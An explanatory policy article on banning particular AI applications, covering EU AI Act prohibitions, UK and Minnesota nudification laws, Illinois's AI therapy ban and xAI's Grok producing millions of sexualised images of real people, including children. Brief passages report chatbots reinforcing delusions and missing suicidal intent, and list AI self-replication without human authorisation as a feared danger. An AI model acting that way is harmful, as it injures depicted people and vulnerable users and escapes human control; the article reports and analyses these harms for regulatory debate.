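# Banning Specific AI Applications: Choosing What to Prohibit, Enforcing the Ban, and Handling Displacement

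## What it means to ban an AI application

A ban on an AI application forbids supplying or using artificial intelligence for a particular purpose, such as identifying faces in a crowd or guessing from a voice whether a call-centre worker is angry. The underlying technology stays legal, and the same model usually has many other uses. The European Union has prohibited eight practices of this kind since February 2025 and added two more in December 2026. In the UK, supplying a tool that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes became a crime in June 2026. Several American cities forbid their police to use face recognition.

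Bans make up a small part of AI regulation. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The most common state rules on companies that build models require disclosure. A ban demands more than disclosure, and much depends on whom it binds, because there are many parties between the lab that builds a model and the person whose photograph ends up on a website.

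### From research to the user

Nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a real person into a fake nude or sexual image, grew out of research on how to generate pictures from written descriptions and how to repaint part of a photograph to match the light and texture around it. This research need not concern nudity. A government could forbid it anyway, but EU legislators chose not to. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which added the nudification ban to the EU's AI Act, leaves companies free to develop the technical capability to generate and alter images.

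A developer then trains a general-purpose model, which can serve many applications, including ones the developer did not intend. The same model may restore a damaged family portrait, change the jacket in a shop's catalogue and remove the clothes from a photo of a stranger. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, run it on their own computer and train it further, and the developer cannot recall it. Rules can apply to the model itself. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates an offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to produce child sexual abuse material, as the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) explains. The offence, in section 72, was not yet in force in July 2026, when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still labelled it "prospective".

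Next, somebody builds a finished system around a model, with a page for uploading the photograph, hidden instructions to the model, a button and perhaps a price. EU law calls this person the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A provider may not have trained any model. In England and Wales, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for generating fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a file or an online service, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. Making the tool is enough, so the offence can apply before anyone has used it, whereas the EU prohibition applies to a provider only once the system goes on the market or into service.

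Deployment means making the system available to users or using it on real people or tasks. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), quotes the EU definition of making a system available, which covers any supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. A free website funded by advertising would qualify. A rule can also bind the intermediaries that the service needs to reach its customers, such as hosts, app stores, search engines and payment processors. Under the UK offence, a host is not liable if it did not know what it was storing and removes the tool promptly on finding out.

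The last party on the path is the user. EU law calls anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, such as an advertising agency, a deployer, unless the use is personal and non-professional. (American writers often use "deployer" for the company running an AI product, which EU law usually calls the provider.) The exception covers a teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph at home, so other law has to deal with the teenager. In the UK, that is criminal law. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force, on 6 February 2026, an offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult. Sharing such an image without consent was already a crime under the Online Safety Act 2023 (Kingsley Napley, 2026).

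These steps are not always separate in real products. Grok, the chatbot and image generator made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a general-purpose tool available on the social network X. People used it to sexualise photographs, and the resulting controversy pushed the UK government to bring its creation offence into force, according to *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a note by the law firm Wiggin. A ban limited to tools sold for undressing people would have missed Grok. The EU prohibition therefore also covers some systems whose providers neglect reasonable safeguards against a foreseeable result.

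### The forms a rule can take

A total ban forbids an application to everyone, without exceptions. Few rules go that far, but the EU prohibition on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits, comes close because it covers public bodies and private companies in every sector. It applies only when several conditions are all met, including that the score leads to unjustified treatment or to treatment in an unrelated part of life.

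Bans with exceptions are more common. EU employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The more exceptions a ban has, the more it resembles a restriction, which permits an application only for certain users, purposes or conditions. But under a ban, anyone who wants to go ahead must still find an exception that fits, and may have to prove that it applies. For example, a defendant charged under the UK's section 99 must show that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use of the tool on people who had not consented.

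Some bans apply to one class of user. The EU rule on live face recognition in public places covers only law enforcement use, so it does not stop companies from making and selling the equipment. Similarly, city bans on police face recognition can leave shops free to scan their customers.

Under a licensing scheme, an application is unlawful until an authority approves a particular operator or operation. EU police who rely on an exception to the live face recognition ban generally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, which amounts to a licence for a single operation. A moratorium is a temporary ban, such as the one the US Space Force placed on generative AI over security concerns. Officials may prefer a moratorium when they do not yet understand a harm, but the activity can resume when the moratorium ends unless someone renews it.

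Rules on capabilities or research, by contrast, apply whatever the eventual use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require the developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Some researchers would go further and require a licence for any training run above a set amount of computing power. In response to chatbots that act as counsellors, Illinois banned AI therapy without restricting the underlying models, while a bill in Tennessee would make it a felony to train a language model to give emotional support. The Institute for Law & AI describes rules that apply early in development as blunter, and rules that apply closer to use as more precise but dependent on somebody monitoring what people do. An application ban leaves the capability in existence, so another company can build it into a new product.

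### Bans on the books

The table lists eight bans and restrictions. The newest is the nudification ban, which takes effect on 2 December 2026 according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). The entries for Illinois, San Francisco and China omit any amendments made after those laws were first adopted.

| Place and law | What it forbids | To whom | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 5(1)(h) | Live face recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public places, outside listed exceptions | Police and others acting for law enforcement | 2 February 2025 |
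| EU: AI Act, Article 5(1)(f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) | AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Providers whose systems have that purpose or lack adequate safeguards; deployers who use a system for that purpose | 2 December 2026 |
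| UK (England and Wales): *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, section 99 | Making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | Anyone, with defences for reasonable precautions and for crime investigation | 29 June 2026 |
| UK (England and Wales): Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, section 138 | Creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Anyone, including private individuals | 6 February 2026 |
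| Illinois: Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Offering therapy conducted by AI; administrative support remains legal | Companies and licensed therapists | August 2025 |
| San Francisco: Administrative Code, chapter 19B | Obtaining or using face recognition | City departments, including the police | 2019 |
| China: measures on the security of face recognition | Installing face recognition devices in hotel rooms, public bathrooms, changing rooms and toilets | Any organisation or individual | 1 June 2025 |

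### Who can impose a ban

The EU legislates for all its member states, and its AI Act also covers providers established elsewhere if they place systems on the EU market (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. The UK Parliament can create criminal offences, and section 99 also covers UK nationals and UK companies acting abroad. In China, national agencies issued the face recognition measures.

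In the United States, the power to ban an AI application is divided among levels of government. A city can easily set rules for its own departments. A state can also bind private companies, but its laws must survive challenges under the federal Constitution. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California, reasoning that the laws were broad enough to chill parody and satire.

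Minnesota has met the same difficulty. Its legislature passed a ban on nudification technology by 197 votes to one, and xAI sued five days before the law was due to take effect on 1 August 2026. Fortune (2026) described the case as a potential test of how far states can go in regulating uses of AI. A district judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) that an appeals court had temporarily blocked the law.

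Federal override is a separate threat to state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with listed laws lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies must consider whether to make grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. The order does not itself cancel any state law.

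The order also calls for a federal statute to displace conflicting state laws, but the statute must exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety and on state governments' own purchase and use of AI. A state ban on fake nudes of children would fit the first exception, and a ban on face recognition by the state's own police would fit the second. A ban on AI therapy for adults would fit neither. The exceptions don't limit the task force, which may sue over any state AI law it considers unlawful.

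A year later Congress had passed no such statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power. Colorado had by then replaced its Act with a weaker one. It did so before any court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, which shows that such pressure can change a state's law without a judgment.

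The leading bill in Congress threatens application bans less than the order might suggest. Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, began in June with a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The later version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for deployers and users, which include most application bans, although a court could narrow that protection by reading "developer" broadly. In November Trahan called for preserving any state law that is more protective than the federal one. For now a state can still pass a ban, but it risks being sued and losing some federal money.

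A government with the power to ban AI applications must still decide which ones to ban, given that the same tools often have lawful uses. It must also work out whether it can enforce the ban, both against operators who hide and against companies with a known address. Finally, it must find out whether the activity stops or moves to another place, supplier, method or time, a shift criminologists call displacement.

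## Choosing which applications to ban

The EU's prohibitions are a natural place to look for a test of what to ban, because legislators gave their reasons in the AI Act's preamble. Their general reason is moral. They wrote in *Recital 28* that AI used for manipulation, exploitation or social control contradicts the Union's values of human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that the banned practices violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature".

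In *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar García Majado describes the Act's list of banned practices as a presumption that no one can rebut. On this view, a company whose product meets the definition of a banned practice cannot avoid the ban by showing that its version does more good than harm.

### The EU's reasons and the missing test

Each of the original eight prohibitions also has a more specific reason. The bans on manipulative techniques and on exploiting people's age, disability or poverty protect people's ability to make their own decisions, and both apply only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. The bans on social scoring, on predicting crime from someone's personality, and on inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data mainly protect people from being judged unfairly. Crime prediction also threatens the presumption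 of innocence, since it casts suspicion on people who have done nothing.

Concern about surveillance led to the bans on scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases and on live face recognition by police. Legislators wrote that live recognition can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining a demonstration. Its errors can also affect some ethnic or age groups more than others, and officers have little opportunity to check the results because they arrive immediately. The preamble objects to emotion recognition because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, which makes the software unreliable, and because employers and schools hold power over the people they monitor.

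These reasons apply more widely than the bans do. García Majado points out that software that misreads emotions in an office will also misread them at a border, where the imbalance of power is greater. The European Parliament tried to extend the emotion recognition ban to policing and migration, and to ban live face recognition for everyone, but failed both times. A defender of the final text could reply that border guards and police have more valuable uses for these tools than a call centre does, though legislators did not spell that argument out. The final ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, and García Majado suggests the reason was political, since several member states already used such tools.

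Most AI systems that fall under an exception to an EU ban are still regulated as "high-risk", a category with its own checks and duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The EU is therefore often choosing between a ban and demanding conditions, so anyone arguing for a ban has to show that the conditions would fail.

The Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year but contains no general test for adding to it. The Commission can add to the high-risk list itself, but changing the prohibited list takes ordinary legislation. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis warn in *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act* that this can take several years. They also found that neither earlier studies nor the Commission's guidelines identify which features of an AI use make it prohibited. They propose seven questions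 about a system's domain, purpose, capability, data, subjects, location and harmful effects. The answers help to decide whether a system falls under an existing ban, but not whether a new ban is justified.

The nudification ban suggests that the speed of legislation is a smaller problem than the lack of a stated test for what to ban. Early in 2026, members of the European Parliament and several governments were proposing to add intimate deepfakes to a bill already under consideration, and the ban took effect that December. Lawmakers will not always have a suitable bill to amend, however. Without a stated test, companies cannot predict which product will be banned next, and campaigners cannot know what they have to prove.

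The EU also describes its Act as risk-based, which implies an approach based more on calculation. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, summarises the regulator's tasks, following the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. The regulator decides who is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, assesses the risks, sorts them into categories and assigns resources to match. Fry objects that nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm from some AI systems, and adds that deciding which risks matter means deciding whose interests matter. If Fry is right, a legislator who waits for a reliable estimate may never act, and acting earlier means making a moral judgment under uncertainty.

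Governments have long banned some kinds of weapons. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them.

### Why some weapons bans hold

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient poisons to cluster munitions, and concludes that success depends on whether states want the restriction and whether it can work in practice. In deciding whether they want a restriction, states weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing and threats to political stability. Military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but nuclear-armed states keep them because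 they give a decisive advantage.

Many successful bans covered weapons of little use, so the historical record may make bans look easier than they are. Chemical weapons are a partial exception. The mere threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and aim, yet most states have given up gas. The ban on permanently blinding lasers held partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. AI regulators can likewise look for applications where a safer product can do the legitimate part of the job, because people lose less when those are banned.

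Whether a ban can work depends on how clear its line is, whether the parties can comply, whether they can check on one another, and how many parties it needs. Simple, total bans have lasted better than partial ones. In the early 20th century, states tried to allow submarines and bombers while forbidding certain uses of them, and the limits collapsed in wartime. Complicated rules survived in the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, but those treaties had only two parties and applied in peacetime. The landmine treaty looks absolute because its drafters put the exceptions into the definitions.

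Choosing what to ban is harder when the technology is new, because drafters have to guess how it will develop. In 1899 states banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas in canisters, and Germany exploited the gap in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise that a ban on a new technology should focus on what the technology is meant to do, as the laser ban does, and avoid technical details. They also argue that a ban on all military AI would be as unworkable as a late-19th-century promise to fight without any industrial technology. Bans on particular uses are more likely to work. The same reasoning supports banning specific applications in civilian life rather than AI as a whole, since "AI" is no easier to define there.

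States mostly respect weapons bans because they fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind. A company that sells nudification tools doesn't face that threat, and breaking a ban becomes more profitable for it when its competitors obey. A ban on these tools therefore has to rely on penalties, which can be imposed only if someone finds the offender.

Scharre and Lamberth found that treaties can last without formal inspections if states can observe one another by other means, such as satellites. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic, citing the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning that an agreement without credible verification may add little security. The more pessimistic view fits many AI applications better, because software on a private server, like work in a germ laboratory, is harder to observe from outside than a battleship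 under construction.

### Red lines and enacted bans

Campaigners for international limits on AI start with the gravest dangers. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. The campaign defines red lines as bans on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, and it wants them to be clear and verifiable. It does not endorse any specific red line, but its examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and deploying systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. Six subjects came up repeatedly in the campaign's workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

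The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the call, had helped set out fuller criteria six months earlier in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). Under these criteria, a red line should be well defined and measurable, and crossing it should cause severe harm and clearly offend social norms. The red line should also apply in the same way in all places, times and contexts.

Russell and the other contributors admit that some of their own examples fail these tests. Whether an answer helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction depends on what that person already knows and intends, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently. Requiring universality would also exclude many sensible national rules. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, for example, would fail because the same software is legal in a shop.

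The laws that governments have passed differ in what they cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in places that have influence but no developer of the most advanced models, including the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil and India. It counted 127 prohibitions, including some in official guidance and in bills that had not passed. Ninety concern what people do with AI, 24 what a system can do, and 13 an outcome.

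The six subjects from the Global Call's workshops account for only 43% of these prohibitions. Only one prohibition deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none deals with offensive hacking. Nine prohibitions on surveillance, eight of them from the EU's AI Act, match none of the six subjects, although the campaign lists mass surveillance among its examples. The study's design explains part of the gap, because Schwab and colleagues left out military AI and did not examine national security rules, which may cover some of the dangers missing from this list.

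Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions were most common where criminal law or online safety law already offered a model. Following these models can be a sound choice even if it leaves worse dangers alone, because courts, police and regulators already enforce similar laws. About half of the prohibitions on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. But regulators can test for a capability before a product is released, whereas they can punish a use only after it has happened.

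Detection is a weak point throughout. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% do not specify who would notice a breach. Of the 39 without conditions or exceptions, 27 specify no means of detection, so finding offenders depends on victims, journalists or ordinary police work.

### A checklist for regulators

Seven questions follow from these debates. One is how severe the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. If compensation or a corrected record can repair the damage, penalties after the harm may be enough. Nobody can take back a fake nude once it has circulated around a school, so a rule that applies earlier is more useful. Harm can also be severe because it affects many people, even if each suffers only a little.

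A regulator should ask whether the people harmed agreed to the risk. An adult who confides in a chatbot is risking their own wellbeing, and a ban overrides that choice. Someone in a crowd or in a stranger's photograph made no such choice. Many cases fall in between, such as an employee who could refuse monitoring only by resigning, or a child using an app alone.

The value of an application's legitimate uses weighs against a ban, as military value does for weapons. Only the value that a ban would remove counts, and this may be small if another product can do the same work. Regulators should also consider lighter rules, such as disclosure, safety testing and licences. They need not wait for each of these to fail before imposing a ban, but they should be able to explain why they would fail. For instance, labelling an image as AI-generated does little to help the person it depicts.

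The remaining questions are practical: whether drafters can describe the application clearly enough for a company's lawyers and engineers to know which products are illegal, whether anyone can detect a breach without searching private computers, and how easily users can get the same result elsewhere. An available substitute weakens the case for a ban if it is equally harmful and strengthens it if it is safer.

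The table applies the checklist to three applications. The entries are judgments, and several are open to dispute.

| Question | Nudification tools | Live face recognition by police | AI therapy chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and irreversibility | High: images spread beyond recall | High if it deters protest; officers can correct some mistaken stops quickly | Potentially fatal for a user in crisis, mild for most |
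| Consent of those harmed | None | None: passers-by cannot opt out | Usually given, but some users are children or in distress |
| Value of legitimate uses | Very low for undressing strangers, high for ordinary photo editing | Considerable, such as finding missing people | Possibly large where therapists are scarce |
| Prospects of lighter rules | Poor | Fair: a court can authorise each operation | Good enough to try: testing, disclosure, referral in a crisis |
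| Definable boundary | Clear for dedicated tools, difficult for general image generators | Fairly clear, apart from the meaning of "live" | Blurred: therapy shades into advice and comfort |
| Detectability | High for public websites, low on private computers | Low for outsiders | High for apps that advertise therapy, low for general chatbots |
| Ease of substitution | Easy for people able to run an open-weight model | Easy: police can search recorded footage | Very easy: users can open a general chatbot |

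The case for a ban is strongest for nudification tools. The victims have not consented, the harm is lasting, and hardly anyone has a good reason to make a fake nude from a stranger's photograph. The UK first tried a narrower rule that made sharing fake intimate images a crime, but a sharing offence applies only after someone has shared the image. The main doubt about a ban is whether users will switch to software that runs on their own computers. Banning every image generator that could produce a nude would address that doubt, but it would also prevent a lot of lawful editing.

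People who agree on the facts about live face recognition can still disagree about whether to ban it. The EU lets police use it to look for certain crime victims, missing people and suspects, and to prevent attacks, generally with prior authorisation. Supporters can point to emergencies in which a few minutes matter. But fear of being identified can keep people away from a demonstration even when no court has authorised a search, because they cannot tell whether one has. People who give this deterrent effect the most weight have reason to prefer a complete ban, like San Francisco's. Banning only live searches may also achieve less than it seems to, since police can search the recording later. The European Parliament proposed strict limits on these later searches too, without success.

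Of the three applications, AI therapy has the weakest case for a ban. Its users choose it, some of them may benefit, and the nearest substitute is a general chatbot, which may be worse.

### Weighing a ban against a restriction

A checklist shows what to consider but not how much each item should count. A simple formula helps with that, at least for the effects that a regulator is willing to put on one scale:

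Net value of a ban = H·c·(1 − d·m) − lost benefits − enforcement cost

H is the harm that the application causes in a year, and c is the share of the activity that the ban stops where it originally took place. The displacement rate, d, is the fraction of the stopped activity that reappears elsewhere. The ratio of harm per case in the displaced activity to harm per case in the original is m, which rises above 1 if users move to a service with fewer safeguards.

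In an invented case, H is 100, c is 0.7, d is 0.4 and m is 1.2. The ban stops 70 units of harm at the original place. Displacement brings back 0.4 × 1.2, or 48%, of that harm, so the net reduction is 36.4 units. Subtracting 9 for lost benefits and 5 for enforcement leaves a net benefit of 22.4.

Now suppose that a restriction, such as a licence with compulsory safety tests, would reduce harm by 25 after allowing for any displacement it causes. It loses only 1 unit of benefits because most legitimate users can carry on, but inspections make it more expensive to run, at 8. Its net value is 16, so the ban is better. The next table changes one invented number at a time and keeps the restriction's net value at 16.

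| Change to the example | Net value of the ban | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | Ban |
| Displacement rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 5.6 | Restriction |
| Displaced activity is half as harmful as the original (m = 0.5) | 42 | Ban |
| Ban stops only half of the activity (c = 0.5) | 12 | Restriction |
| Lost benefits rise from 9 to 20 | 11.4 | Restriction |

With the other numbers unchanged, the ban does worse than the restriction once the displacement rate d passes about 0.48. Above about 0.67 it is worse than doing nothing, and above about 0.83 it increases total harm even before counting costs. The result also depends on what displaced users switch to. If they switch to something half as harmful, the ban beats the restriction at any displacement rate.

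A regulator rarely knows d in advance and has to estimate it separately, but a reasonable average is enough for this calculation. If d is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and m doesn't rise or fall with d, the ban's expected value is the same as at d = 0.5. In the example, that is 14, which is less than the value of the restriction.

The formula also has moral limits. Someone who thinks undressing a stranger's photograph violates that person's rights will not count users' amusement as a benefit that offsets the violation. They can set the lost benefits of banning such uses to zero, but they still need to consider displacement, because a ban that only moves the violations elsewhere leaves as many victims. The single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A ban on AI therapy, for example, could protect a few people in great danger while taking modest help away from many others.

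### Illinois bans AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois banned anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* also limits how professionals can use AI. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate with clients therapeutically, or detect emotions or mental states. AI can draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it.

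Professionals can still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the client must agree in writing before AI is used for these tasks. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Its penalties of up to $10,000 per violation apply to providers and professionals, not to people who seek help.

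The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including "unregulated" AI. Legislators passed it unanimously. In a press release from the state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025), the Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers called it a win for public protection and "professional integrity". Therapists know the dangers of bad therapy, but they also compete with chatbots for clients, so their support is weaker evidence than a trial would be. The Act contains no findings about how often chatbots harm or help users.

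By then there was evidence on both sides. Jared Moore and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models sometimes expressed stigma towards people with mental illness and played along with delusions, and that some missed signs of suicidal intent. Later that August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Such cases show how serious the harm can be but not how common it is, and ChatGPT is a general chatbot rather than a therapy product.

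The best-known trial of a purpose-built therapy chatbot found benefits. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College gave Therabot, a chatbot they had developed, to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51% among the Therabot users, a greater improvement than in the waiting-list group. Because the comparison was with a waiting list, the trial cannot show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations, a protection that a commercial app may lack. This trial and the study by Moore and colleagues tested systems much older than those of late 2026, so the benefits and dangers they found may not hold for current products.

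This evidence supports a restriction better than a ban. A carefully designed and supervised chatbot helped people, while general chatbots sometimes failed in dangerous ways. Yet the Illinois law applies most clearly to chatbots built for therapy, and a company that advertises an AI therapist clearly breaks it. A general chatbot that comforts a distressed user may not break the law, because its maker does not claim to offer therapy, although the Act defines therapy broadly enough for the state to argue that this counts.

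The company behind Ash, an AI therapy app, made a similar complaint. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the company had told users in Illinois that the law banned apps like Ash but left the chatbots that worried legislators free to cause harm. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the wording of the Act partly supports the complaint.

Utah chose a lighter rule the same year. It allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human, and it limits advertising and the sale of users' data. Disclosure alone would not stop a chatbot from giving a suicidal user bad advice. A stricter rule could require a clinical trial before launch and a human on call for emergencies. Therabot's developers could probably have met those conditions, but no amount of evidence would make an unsupervised version legal in Illinois.

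Enforcement in Illinois relies on complaints from the public, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. The department can investigate any suspected violation and must hold a hearing before it imposes a penalty. Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of offence, because satisfied users have no reason to report an app and people in crisis may be unable to. The law has still had an effect, since Ash blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clarity about the rules. Whether the ban made those users safer depends on whether they found a human therapist, turned to a general chatbot or went without help, and a complaint system will not collect that information.

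## Writing the prohibition

The Illinois therapy ban depends largely on what a company claims to offer, so a general chatbot may not be covered. Anyone drafting a ban has to close gaps like that without restricting lawful products. They must decide which act to forbid, for what purpose, whom to protect, what to exempt, and when legislators should review the rule.

The EU faced all of these decisions in 2026, when it banned AI systems that produce fake intimate images of real people or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the two bans to the AI Act as Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb), along with paragraphs 5(1a) and 5(1b), which narrow them. Its recitals, the numbered explanations in the preamble, give reasons and examples. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

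### The act, the purpose and the people protected

Both bans forbid placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Legislators could have banned only supply, since a few suppliers serve many users, but then an advertising agency could have misused a lawful image editor without breaking the ban.

Some laws go further and forbid possession. The UK's offence on tools for making child sexual abuse images, which was not yet in force in July 2026, covers possession of them and carries up to five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Section 99, the offence on tools for fake intimate images, does not extend to possession, so someone in England can keep such a program without breaching it. Using the program to make an intimate image of an adult without their consent is still a crime.

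The EU's adult ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so a believable nude of a politician would count even if the scene were set on the moon. The ban doesn't cover cartoons or invented people. Consent must be explicit and must cover the particular generation or manipulation, so posing for a nude photograph does not count as consent to a fake one.

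Paragraph 5(1b) excludes edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. Someone who uses AI to brighten a stolen nude photograph does not breach this ban, though they may breach other laws.

The ban's scope depends most on the definition of intimate parts. Recital 12 lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and it leaves out realistic pictures of partly undressed people in which none of these is visible. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini is therefore outside the ban unless it shows sexually explicit activity. Legislators described the ban as closely tailored so that it would be a justified limit on free expression, but this leaves many humiliating images outside it.

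The ban on child sexual abuse material is wider. It takes its definitions from a 2011 EU directive, has no exception for consent, and does not require the child to be a real, identifiable person. The exclusion for small edits does not apply either.

### The Grok episode

The best-known case of the harm involved a general-purpose tool. Around the end of 2025, xAI gave Grok an editing feature that let X users alter photographs of real people with instructions such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to a news report on LexisNexis. Grok posted the altered pictures on X, where a victim's friends and colleagues could see them.

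The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*), and the group identified 101 sexualised images of children. It then multiplied both counts by about 230 to estimate the totals.

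The New York Times (2026) ran 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January through two AI models. One identified images of women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. People then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two results are compatible, because the newspaper counted only women and covered a shorter period.

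The sampling error in the campaign group's larger figure is small, at about 30,000 either way. It is proportionally larger for the smaller figure, since the 101 cases in the sample are consistent with about 19,000 to 28,000 images of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample doesn't support that number as a minimum. Some sexualised images of children may also fall outside the legal definition of abuse material. One example in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* is a schoolgirl's selfie that a user had altered to show her in a bikini.

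The same caution applies to the three million figure. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that the group did not assess whether the people shown had consented, and its examples include adults in bikinis. The estimates establish that Grok sexualised people on an enormous scale, but they do not show how many of the images the EU ban would now cover.

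X at first held users responsible. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account warned of consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. The company limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers to undressing edits on 14 January, according to The Independent. It also blocked the feature in places where such edits were illegal. Removing the existing pictures took longer. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in a campaign group's sample were still accessible on X, Engadget reported, and some images could still be opened at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone.

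Several countries banned Grok altogether. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission began its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.

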